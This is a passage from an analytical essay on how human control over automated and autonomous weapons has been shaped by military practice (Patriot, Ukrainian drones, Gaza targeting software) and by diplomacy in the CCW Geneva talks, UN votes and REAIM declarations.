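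By the 1970s, missiles that skimmed the sea could reach a ship before its crew had time to respond, so navies turned to weapons that detect, track and fire automatically, such as the Soviet AK-630M and the American Phalanx. Several short-range systems in the catalogue take about six seconds from detecting a target to firing at it. The operator chooses when to switch on the automatic mode and can override it, but has barely enough time to read the screen before the weapon fires.

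The Patriot, which the US Army introduced in the mid-1980s, shows how an operator's job can shrink in stages. In semi-automatic mode, the software recommends actions and the crew makes the critical decisions. In automatic mode, once the crew sets the system to "ready", it can fire unless somebody stops it. A software upgrade in the late 1980s let the Patriot attack ballistic missiles. These arrive too fast for people to work through each step, so the army used automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War.

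According to official figures, the Patriot destroyed 79 per cent of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel. A congressional report later put its success rate below 9 per cent, but by then the system had an excellent reputation. Over the next twelve years the army assigned less experienced crews to it and trained them less. The crews now had little to do for long periods, then a few seconds to notice that the software was wrong.

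During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot air defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three airmen. These were two of the system's eleven engagements. The software had mistaken the Tornado for a missile that homes in on radars, and the aircraft did not answer the electronic signal used to identify friendly forces. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and the officer in charge was 22 and had just finished training. The army already knew that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but had repeatedly said that a technical fix was coming.

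Since 1987, American law has forbidden missile defences to use lethal force "except by affirmative human decision", but it does not define the phrase. John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for many years, concluded that the army could satisfy this requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. Governments kept adding automation to such systems, which Bode and Watts interpret as implicit acceptance of a reduced human role. Officials also tended to blame accidents on human error, which drew attention away from the systems' design. Campaigners against autonomous weapons contributed to this acceptance by treating the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome as unproblematic.

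This account is persuasive about operators but less persuasive that the acceptance was tacit. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons openly allowed supervised automatic defences for ships and bases, as long as they did not select people as targets. Governments therefore accepted a fairly narrow use, in which machines shoot at missiles and aircraft near the ships or bases they protect. This doesn't mean they accepted the same supervision for drones that hunt soldiers.

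The accidents are also a biased sample, because outsiders learn what operators do from accidents. Bode says in the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* that such failures prompted more people to speak up. Nobody can count the times an operator correctly overruled the software. Excessive trust did not cause every disaster, either. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, its instruments had tracked the aircraft correctly and the crew disregarded them. Engineers can also give operators a larger role. They added an infrared camera to the French Crotale system so that crews could see what they were about to shoot.

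### Decisions made in peacetime

The lawyer Asaf Lubin places the important moment even earlier, in the years before a war. International law regulates when states may go to war and how they fight, but his *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (2025) argues that it has few rules on how they prepare. "Jus ante bellum" is a term from moral philosophy for just preparation for war. Designers of military AI make thousands of choices, such as which data to train on and how confident the software must be before it raises an alert. Each choice builds in a view of the law or of acceptable risk that soldiers then work within.

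Lubin illustrates this with an imaginary fleet of drones called Emberstrike. Its developers train it on battles in open countryside, and a government then sends it into a city. It flags people repairing rooftop antennas as threats and produces more alerts than anyone can check. Commanders comply with the rule that a person must approve every strike by approving strikes in bulk, so the rule no longer protects anyone.

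Lubin calls the example deliberately exaggerated, and a thought experiment cannot show how often this happens, but the Patriot offers a real parallel. Its designers based the profile of an enemy radar-seeking missile on the many types available worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have, and this contributed to the loss of the Tornado. They made that choice years before the war, and the young lieutenant who had to rely on the profile had a minute to think.

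"Fixing" is too strong a word for the effect on later conduct, since armies can update software, and the Patriot has had many upgrades. But an update corrects only the faults people have noticed, and many faults become visible only in combat.

### Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

Jamming drives the use of AI in Ukraine, because a remotely piloted drone often loses its radio link in the last few hundred metres of its flight. Ukraine's defence ministry described its response in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). The drone navigates by comparing the landscape with stored satellite images, then switches from manual to autonomous control for the final approach. During that approach, software recognises military equipment in the video and adjusts the flight path.

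Semi-autonomous targeting by drones has improved quickly. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a mid-2025 assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, describes a Russian Lancet drone that locked onto an armoured vehicle and then swerved into a pile of debris. In July 2026, RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, described cheap Ukrainian strike drones that have ranges of 30 to 200 kilometres and home in on their targets semi-autonomously. Analysts counted 130 strikes by drones of this class on Russian logistics vehicles in May.

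In most of these attacks, a person has still chosen the target. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that the systems typically do not find, select and attack targets entirely on their own. A programmer in Ukraine's National Guard used the phrase "task-level autonomy" in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*.

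The evidence for attacks without any human choice of target has grown during 2026. In May, *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026) still described it as unclear whether such weapons had killed anyone. In June, *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (Lrytas, 2026), a Lithuanian article based on reporting by New Scientist, described soldiers killed by fully autonomous drones. At a press conference organised by the Ukrainian embassy, the manufacturer called it a test that had gone no further. In August, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reported that Ukrainian investigators had found object-recognition software in the wreckage of a Russian drone. Ukraine has an interest in this account, and software on board does not prove that nobody approved the strike. But the code was unencrypted, so the investigators could read what the drone was looking for. Outsiders can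 evidently sometimes check how a drone worked, at least until armies start encrypting the software.

In Gaza, the dispute is over how carefully people checked the targets that software proposed. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported, based on interviews with six intelligence officers, that the army had used a program called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The army replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts examined each target independently.

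The United States has been more open. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, said his forces were using AI tools to sift data and had cut some work from hours or days to seconds. He added that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

Israel and the United States thus gave much the same defence, that a person decides. Neither argued that software could choose targets alone or specified how much checking a decision requires. AutoNorms, Bode's research project, told the UN that people officially remain in control when software supports their choice of targets, but that their actual role is in doubt. Bode (2026) attributed part of the problem to "automation bias", the habit of relying too heavily on a machine's output and missing its mistakes. If governments keep accepting formal human approval as adequate,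 it will become the standard.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, military procurement raised the related question of whether a supplier may limit how an army uses its AI. In January the Trump administration adopted a strategy for an "AI-first" fighting force. In February, as Creutz recounts, the Pentagon ended its cooperation with the AI company Anthropic, which refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the government designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

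Courts have ruled differently on two designations made under separate laws. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company requested a rehearing on 13 October. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

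Neither dispute settled whether autonomous weapons are lawful. Refusing a supplier's conditions also does not show that a government plans to do what they forbid, since any army would dislike a contractor that could restrict it in wartime. The episode still matters for practice because a contract clause could have limited American conduct without a treaty, and the government accepted months of litigation rather than agree to such a clause. Other suppliers now know that asking for one may harm them.

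### What the public will accept

Public opposition could stop a military routine from becoming an accepted norm. In a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans for the political scientist Charli Carpenter, 55 per cent opposed autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz tested how firm such opposition was with two survey experiments in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). Americans became significantly more supportive of developing these weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. They were also much more willing to use them if this would protect American troops.

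Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka found similarly flexible opinions in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), another experiment with Americans. Those opinions depended heavily on whether people believed autonomous weapons made more mistakes than weapons under human control.

These experiments measured only Americans' reactions to short hypothetical descriptions. People might respond differently to pictures of a real massacre. Still, the effect of rivals suggests that the practice could spread as one country's deployment weakens opposition in another, whose own deployment then gives the first a reason to continue. Bode and Huelss cite drones as a precedent. In 2013, three-quarters of American voters approved of drone strikes on people and other targets deemed a threat, although lawyers still disputed the legality of many strikes.

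### When practice falls short of a norm

Critics of Bode and Huelss can reply that much of this is only habit. Governments cannot share expectations about conduct they don't know about, and few foreign ministries know how long another army's analysts spend on each target. Their silence is therefore weak evidence of acceptance. Bode and Huelss could answer that procedural norms need to exist only within armed forces. That may be true, but it would not show that states share the officers' expectations.

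Similar conduct can also have a common cause. Russia, France and the United States built air defences that react within seconds because they all faced fast missiles, and they might have done so without any shared idea of what was appropriate. This is the realist objection again, and the air defence catalogue cannot be used to answer it, because nearly every country in it faced the same threat.

Denials of autonomous use suggest that the older expectation survives. After a UN panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had attacked fighters in Libya autonomously, the manufacturer said that an operator carried out every mission. Bode points out that the company had previously advertised an autonomous mode. It presumably dropped this selling point under scrutiny because it expected disapproval. The title of UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*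 also implies that other people expect a justification.

If a military use of AI in weapons were accepted, governments would describe it openly, put it in their official rules, and hear no objection from other governments that knew about it. So far, the evidence of acceptance varies with the kind of weapon.

| Sign of acceptance | Automated air defence | Targets proposed by software | Attacks on people that nobody approved |
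|---|---|---|---|
| Governments describe it openly | Yes | The United States does, while Israel disputes the reports | Rarely |
| Official rules allow it | Yes, for defending ships and bases | Yes, if a person approves, but the amount of checking is vague | Pentagon rules allow it after senior review |
| Informed governments don't object | Mostly | Mixed, after the bombing of Gaza | Too few confirmed cases to tell |

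Autonomous guidance in the last stage of an attack is probably accepted, as autonomous air defence is, since Ukraine describes it publicly and few governments have objected. Attacks in which no person chose the target are still far from accepted. If governments responded to a well-documented case by condemning only the deaths and not the absence of a human decision, the expectation that a person chooses the target would have weakened.

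### The three tests

More than one outcome was possible, even where technology strongly favoured one option. Fast missiles made automatic firing almost unavoidable, but the US Army did not have to cut its crews' training. In Ukraine, both sides had an alternative to autonomy in drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot disrupt. The Institute for the Study of War found that they expanded their use of these drones in response to early problems with AI. The cable limits a drone's range, so these drones cannot replace autonomous ones everywhere.

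Feedback is stronger for military use than for any of the prohibitions. Crews who rarely make decisions lose the skill to make them, which makes the automatic mode harder to give up. After the 2003 accidents, the army required Patriot crews to get specific permission from air force controllers before firing. In a rare insider account of the drawbacks of restoring human control, Hawley wrote that the decision "took Patriot out of the fight" against ballistic missiles, because there was too little time to ask. Rivalry adds to the pressure to automate, since an army that insists on a pilot's approval will lose more drones to jamming than an enemy that doesn't.

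The third test gives different results for the two things that might be locked in. The army's reaction in 2003 shows that a military can tighten a routine once it has a strong reason, although the army kept the automation and changed the training little. The expectation that a person approves each attack has come under pressure more recently. The US government now wants fewer limits on military AI, yet its commanders still tell the public that people decide. Ukraine has the most to gain from dropping the requirement, yet the manufacturer behind its reported autonomous attack presented the attack as a test.

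## How forum rules and vocabulary shaped the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats in Geneva tried to define how much human control over autonomous weapons is enough, while armed forces worked it out through use. Two choices made before the diplomats first met in 2014 still limited what they could agree on in November 2026. Governments had taken the subject to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where any party can block a decision, and the Pentagon and campaigners had adopted competing phrases for the human role in an attack.

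### Why the subject went to the CCW

In 2013 governments could have discussed autonomous weapons outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). That May, Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, presented a report on the weapons to the Human Rights Council, which decides by majority vote. He asked governments to halt development until they had agreed on rules, and he worried that governments might use the weapons for repression at home as well as in war. In November, France, which was chairing the CCW's yearly meeting, persuaded the parties to hold four days of informal talks the following spring.

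The CCW was an attractive forum because every major military power belonged to it, its diplomats knew weapons law, and it had banned blinding lasers before armies fielded them widely. But any party could veto a decision. Russia did so in 2018 to cut the next year's meetings from ten days to seven, and again in March 2022, weeks after invading Ukraine, when it refused to accept the agenda and the experts could only meet informally. In December 2021, after eight years of debate, the parties failed to agree to start treaty talks. *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) named the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel among the opponents.

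The choice of forum also narrowed the subject. In 2013 the parties agreed to discuss "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems" within the purposes of the CCW, a treaty about armed conflict. This excluded police and border guards and gave human rights law a minor place. In September 2026 Human Rights Watch (2026) was still asking delegates to keep a reference to "applicable international law", because those words cover human rights as well as the laws of war. The 2013 wording also remains, although governments never settled what "lethal" adds. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that the group's chair had removed a definition of the word from the draft by January 2026.

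### Judgment and control

The Pentagon's directive of November 2012 requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". A few months later the British campaign group Article 36 proposed a different standard, "meaningful human control".

Requiring human control and requiring human judgment can lead to opposite conclusions about the same weapon. An officer who studies the evidence and fires a homing missile at a warship beyond the horizon has exercised judgment, but nobody can call the missile back. A crew that watches an automatic air defence system and can press a button to stop it, but has no time to think, has a kind of control and exercises almost no judgment. American officials preferred "judgment" partly because a strict reading of "control" could count against weapons like the homing missile, which militaries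 have used for decades.

The adjectives also differ. An "appropriate" level can be very low if an army decides that the circumstances call for little. "Meaningful" implies a minimum, although campaigners did not specify it in 2013.

Neither phrase could get through a consensus forum. The eleven guiding principles of 2019 instead call for "human-machine interaction" to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the law. No government had reason to object, because every weapon involves some interaction between a person and a machine. The principles also say that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained". A court could use this to decide whom to hold responsible, but not to determine what that person must have done before the attack.

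From 2024 the Dutch chair of the expert group, Robert in den Bosch, collected possible treaty language in a "rolling text", a draft he revised after each round. The December 2025 version (CCW GGE on LAWS, *Rolling Text*, 2026) combined the two traditions as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Acheson reports that the chair had also moved the phrase from the part of the draft about existing law to the part about duties specific to autonomous weapons. This made human control look like a new obligation.

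| Year | Text | Words for the human role |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Pentagon directive | "appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| 2013 | Campaigners' proposal | "meaningful human control" |
| 2019 | CCW guiding principles | "human-machine interaction" |
| 2025 | Chair's rolling text | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" |
| 2026 | Report of the CCW expert group | "control and human judgment" |

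In the group's last week, delegates argued over whether to keep "human control" in paragraph 36 of the draft. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegate said the concept was needed to establish who would be legally responsible if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. Human Rights Watch urged delegates to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The agreed wording attaches it only to "judgment".

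The phrase therefore kept the American half almost intact but lost both qualifiers from the campaigners' half. Without them, an army might argue that a timer or a geographical limit in the software is "control", even if nobody is watching. Delegates at the preparatory meeting a week later interpreted the words differently, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. France said the report confirmed that people exercise control over autonomous systems. Italy said they might do so "directly or indirectly". Russia agreed that human control was important and wanted each state to choose what form it took.

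Lawyers have tried to fill the gap. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), from the German parliament's research service, considers criteria for human control such as whether the operator understands the system, can predict what it will do and can intervene effectively. It treats drones that have lost their radio link as a special case. Loss of the link is the most common reason for giving a drone autonomy in Ukraine, but the CCW talks have not settled that case.

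### Prohibit some systems, regulate the rest

The talks also produced a common structure for rules, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. It would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict how armies use the others, for example by limiting the area, duration or types of target.

The ICRC gave the two-tier approach its best-known form in May 2021, when it proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects a user can't sufficiently predict and those designed to attack people, and regulating the rest. European governments proposed their own two-tier rules in 2022, and China distinguished "unacceptable" from "acceptable" autonomous weapons. In 2023 the United States and five allies, including Britain and Japan, submitted draft articles on "prohibitions and other regulatory measures".

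Many governments could accept the two-tier structure because it left open what belonged in each tier. The ICRC wanted the upper tier to contain new bans. The American draft filled it mainly with weapons that the laws of war already forbid, such as those that no one could aim at a lawful target, so campaigners got the word "prohibition" while armies kept nearly all their weapons.

The rolling text followed the American approach on this point. Its December 2025 version prohibited using autonomous weapons to attack civilians, which is illegal with any weapon. States were also not to make or acquire autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, except in the small numbers needed for training and countermeasures. In a working paper on the August draft, the ICRC (2026) welcomed the ban on using systems whose effects an attacker cannot anticipate and limit, and said it gave practical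 form to the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. No version banned weapons that target people. On 3 December 2026, the ICRC issued a call to "revisit" such a ban, which it had proposed five years earlier.

### The text of 4 September 2026

The experts adopted their report by consensus at the end of the last day of their mandate, after stopping the clock. The subtitle of *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) raises the question of whether this was "consensus without agreement".

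The main advance was a description of the weapons themselves, in paragraph 25, which the United States said had long eluded the group. At the last session before the adoption, in den Bosch read out his understanding of it. According to the United Nations transcript, the test is what a system "is capable of", and the group had considered and rejected tests based on its purpose or primary function. This test is broader than the one in the 1995 protocol on lasers, which covers only weapons "specifically designed" to blind. A manufacturer could not escape the description by saying that it built an autonomous mode for another purpose.

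The chair also explained when a human choice of target takes a weapon outside the description. A weapon falls outside if soldiers pick out a particular formation for it to attack, but is covered if they specify only a category, such as tanks, and the weapon selects which ones to attack. Most Ukrainian drones that guide themselves in the final approach would therefore fall outside, because a pilot has already chosen the vehicle.

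The rest of the report affirms that the laws of war apply, states prohibitions, requires control and human judgment, and lists measures to reduce risk and hold people accountable. Opponents of a treaty had also secured language to limit the report's effect. The report recommends that the November conference endorse these elements "without prejudging" the nature of any instrument. Türkiye put on record that "must" in the text refers only to duties a state already has, that the references to human judgment set no new legal standard, and that the text should not become the basis for a treaty.

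Several delegations regretted what had been dropped from the text. Austria complained that a few governments had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute to a text that had taken three years. France listed subjects that still needed work, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's power to change its own mission. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how people should exercise judgment and control, and of any mention of ethics. The gap on modifications is serious, because a software update could add an autonomous mode to a drone that lawyers had approved without one.

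Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the report from the talks did not show how far they had come but was still a sufficient foundation for negotiations. AFP reported that Stop Killer Robots blamed the United States, Russia and their allies for trying to weaken the text. The United States praised the outcome and singled out the paragraphs on control and human judgment as a critical advance.

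### Votes in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so its votes show how governments would divide if none had a veto. In 2024 only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against its yearly resolution on autonomous weapons. The United States and Israel joined them in November 2025, when the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the next resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it that December by 164 to 6.

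On 29 October 2026 the committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The five opponents were the same as the year before (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). They did not include the United Kingdom or India, which had helped block treaty talks in 2021.

The United States also changed its position in 2025 on a separate resolution on military uses of AI, which set up three days of talks for 2026. It had supported a similar text a year earlier. It now objected to an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

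The 163 votes are weaker support for a treaty than they look, because an "instrument" need not be binding. The vote also did little to get around the veto, because the Assembly returned the question to the forum where any one of the five opponents could block it. The Assembly could have opened negotiations itself, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

### The November conference

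Before the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the subject, then suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Both proposals would have committed the parties to negotiate a binding protocol.

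Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. Løvold reports that a clear majority still backed Schialer's plan early in the week, and that a dozen states wanted the one-year deadline. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published its count, titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but the 98 include states that were only open to negotiating one.

The United States preferred voluntary norms, Jurist reports. Russia argued that the laws of war already covered autonomous weapons and that the talks had to balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. By Thursday evening, the draft mandate listed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". Delegates had also added wording that the result would mainly clarify or codify existing law.

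Through Friday night, the majority gradually gave up on a binding result. A "framework protocol" became a "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then one with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the proposal was to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". That left the instrument's legal status open, but Russia still refused. The Russian head of delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

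The words that Russia struck out come almost directly from the treaty's title, which begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons". They also named the two tiers of the structure that most governments had accepted as their starting point. The instructions for 2027 and 2028 therefore omit that structure, though the experts may still use it. At the end, the experts will recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and the parties will have to agree on that by consensus too.

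The majority could also have used the veto. In October Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject any mandate without a specified outcome as "a meaningless waste of resources", but none did. Only the governments that wanted new rules stood to lose if the talks collapsed, because they had no other talks.

### Staying in the CCW or leaving it

SIPRI (2025) wrote that governments would have to extend, adapt or replace the process when the expert group's mandate ran out in 2026. They extended it, with support from some governments that wanted a treaty. South Africa asked for a negotiating mandate in September but warned that moving the talks elsewhere would deepen divisions. South Korea wanted all the major states involved. They reason that a rule on a weapon achieves little without the countries that build it, and that in the CCW the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel at least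 have to answer arguments and put their names to texts. The September description of autonomous weapons shows that this can produce a result.

Keeping the talks in Geneva takes time and probably means losing content. The experts had 30 days of formal meetings in three years, and the draft lost paragraphs in the final week. Meanwhile armies keep deploying autonomous weapons. In September the United States proposed that states exchange information on their practice, so that it "would directly inform the elaboration of an instrument". The exchanges would make secretive armies a little more open, but they would also let the countries already using these weapons write more of their own practice into the text with each year of delay.

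Consensus in the CCW rests on procedural rules and habit, and the convention itself offers a way around it. Article 8 lets a majority of parties call a conference on a new protocol, open to all states. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) puts the majority at 65 and counts 66 parties that had already said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Panama raised the option in September. But declaring readiness is easier than making a written request over American and Russian objections. Article 8 also says that such a conference must adopt protocols "in the same manner as the Convention", which governments adopted by consensus in 1980, so opponents could attend and claim their veto again.

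Governments could also negotiate through the General Assembly, or outside the UN as they did for landmines in the Ottawa process. The case for the Assembly is that every state belongs to it and that it can consider police use and ethics as well as the laws of war. *Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant, and should be banned*, an article in Løvold's newsletter, cites a report by the UN Secretary-General that notes the Assembly's universal membership and sets 2026 as the deadline for a treaty. A treaty negotiated outside the CCW could ban weapons that target people, which no CCW draft has done.

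The main drawback of a ban on autonomous weapons is that many important governments would not join. Those that voted no in New York would stay out, as would others that are developing such weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 nuclear ban, although 122 governments voted for it. The landmine treaty changed its members' behavior but protected few people from armies outside it. A ban on autonomous weapons would bind fewer major producers than the landmine treaty did, because the technology is valuable to countries that feel threatened, including several that have just left that treaty.

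The history of cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, suggests that talks inside and outside the CCW affect each other. After the CCW failed to act in 2006, Norway started a separate process in February 2007. Within months the United States dropped its opposition to CCW talks on these weapons, and that November the parties agreed to "negotiate" a proposal on them. The outside process had led the CCW to accept the word that Russia refused in 2026. But the separate treaty was ready in 2008, and in 2011 about 50 governments rejected the CCW's draft because it was weaker than the treaty they already had. This left the major producers with no rule specific to cluster munitions.

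This is the best argument for starting a separate process soon. Such a process might produce a treaty among willing states and make the United States more likely to accept binding talks in Geneva. The second effect is less likely now than in 2007, because Washington has become more hostile to international rules on AI and Russia has shown that it will block wording as minor as a single verb.

### What thirteen years of talks fixed

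The talks have fixed procedure most firmly. Each mandate took its place in a sequence that the parties could extend but not leave.

| Year | What the parties told their experts to do |
|---|---|
| 2013 | "discuss the questions" that the technology raises |
| 2016 | "explore and agree on possible recommendations" |
| 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
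| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Each new mandate has moved the subject of the work forward, from questions to an instrument, which gives the Swiss foreign ministry some grounds for calling the 2026 mandate a significant step. But the verbs in the mandates have hardly changed, and when delegates needed a word that Russia would accept, they went back to one from 2021.

The vocabulary is partly fixed. Nobody now disputes that a text must address both judgment and control, and India described the 2026 elements as building on the 2019 principles. But the adjectives were still unsettled in the final week, whereas in space law twenty consecutive words passed from a declaration into a treaty. The phrase "meaningful human control" has succeeded most outside the CCW, in speeches and in the demands of the ICRC. Within the CCW, it has defined what states debate, but no agreed text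 includes it.

Governments have agreed on little that could become fixed. They agree that existing law applies, that some systems are already illegal, and roughly which weapons they are talking about. Rabitz expects early texts to harden into law with little change, but the Geneva text lost content as adoption approached. Governments that opposed a treaty could see that others meant to build on the text, and the possibility of lock-in led these opponents to bargain harder over its nonbinding wording.

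### The three tests

States could have chosen a different forum in 2013, when the Human Rights Council already had a report before it and campaigners had only just begun their work. Another forum would probably have produced a stronger text sooner, given the large majorities at the UN in New York. But it would not have changed what the United States and Russia wanted, so a realist can fairly say that the choice of forum decided whether a text would exist and how strong it would be, while states' interests decided which of them it would bind. The wording could also have been different. If the Pentagon had not published its phrase first, campaigners might have faced less resistance to theirs, though American lawyers would have had the same reasons to dislike it.

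Officials cite the feedback that keeps the talks in this forum. Delegations have built up thirteen years of expertise and drafts there, and governments on both sides of the treaty question warn that moving the talks would fragment the rules. The consensus rule is also hard to change, because changing it would require consensus. Article 8 gives a majority a legal way around the rule, but no one has yet used it for these weapons.

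Most governments in the talks are frustrated with the CCW and now have an interest in leaving it. In 1996 Canada took five months to lead supporters of a landmine ban out of it. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons had the same reason to leave in December 2021 but stayed, and in November 2026 they accepted two more years of talks there. Their staying is good evidence of lock-in, although they may also believe that this treaty needs the major powers more than the mine ban did. The wording has had a milder test of lock-in. The Trump administration turned against the General Assembly's resolutions in 2025 but still accepted a text requiring control and human judgment in 2026. It gave up little, because "human judgment" was the Pentagon's own term and the text no longer specified that control be human.

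## Why support for military AI declarations rose and then fell

A government that dislikes a political declaration can decline to endorse it but can't veto it. Declarations therefore let governments that wanted norms for military AI avoid the consensus rule that held up the Geneva talks. These governments wrote three declarations at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), and the United States wrote another. REAIM endorsements rose from 57 governments in 2023 to 63 in 2024, then fell to 45 in 2026.

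### What governments endorsed

About 2,000 people from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups attended the first summit, held in The Hague in February 2023, according to the Dutch government (2023), which organised it with South Korea. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023) reports that 57 governments endorsed the outcome. They included every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, which the hosts had not invited. India, Israel, Brazil and South Africa did not endorse it. China endorsed it but recommended working through the UN, according to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*.

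The REAIM (2023) Call to Action was easy to endorse. Governments pledged to ensure that people "remain responsible and accountable for decisions" and invited each other to write national strategies. They also acknowledged the dilemma that an army that adopts AI too slowly may be at a disadvantage, while one that adopts it before enough testing may cause accidental harm.

At the same summit, the United States presented its own declaration, which drew on the Pentagon's existing rules for "responsible AI". Eight months later, no other government had publicly joined. An official of Stop Killer Robots called the declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years", because campaigners saw it as an attempt to undermine a treaty.

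The State Department negotiated changes, and in November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the new version. By the end of 2024 there were 58, according to Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. The final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* lists ten measures. States should, for example:

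- have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems;
- let their own defence staff audit how a system was built;
- train users not to trust its output automatically;
- test it throughout its life;
- be able to switch it off if it misbehaves.

In a commentary, Steene and Jenks (2023) stress that endorsing states take on no new legal duties, and explain that the declaration covers far more than weapons, including software for payroll and promotions. Steene helped develop the declaration at the Pentagon.

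Much of the declaration's wording came from earlier American and allied documents. The first draft repeated the phrase "deliberate steps" against unintended bias from the Pentagon's own principles, and the final version uses NATO's wording, "proactive steps". In *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, Depp (2024) considers most of the edits improvements or trivial, but makes an exception for the negotiators' deletion of a sentence on nuclear weapons.

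The second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced the most demanding text on the human role, the Blueprint for Action (REAIM 2024). In it, 63 governments agreed that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines". They also called for measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force", combining the Pentagon's preferred term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control". China, India and Israel attended the summit but did not endorse the Blueprint.

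Only 35 of the 85 governments at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed its text on the closing day in February 2026. Three weeks later the total had reached 40, and *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Foreign Ministry, 2026) lists 45. *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026), the most practical of the three summits' documents, recommends that governments keep audit trails, report incidents, appoint an official responsible for AI, and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis.

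The drafters weakened the language on the human role, though, by leaving out human control over the use of force. They wrote that decision-support software should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". They also wrote that the appropriate level of human involvement depends on the context, the system's function, and its risks and benefits, so an army could justify very little involvement.

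| Text | Endorsements | United States | China | On the human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | 57 | Yes | Yes | People remain responsible and accountable |
| US declaration, November 2023 | 58 by the end of 2024 | Yes | No | Trained users make "context-informed judgments" |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 63 | Yes | No | Judgement and control over the use of force |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 45 | No | No | Software supports human judgement |

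### The sentence on nuclear weapons

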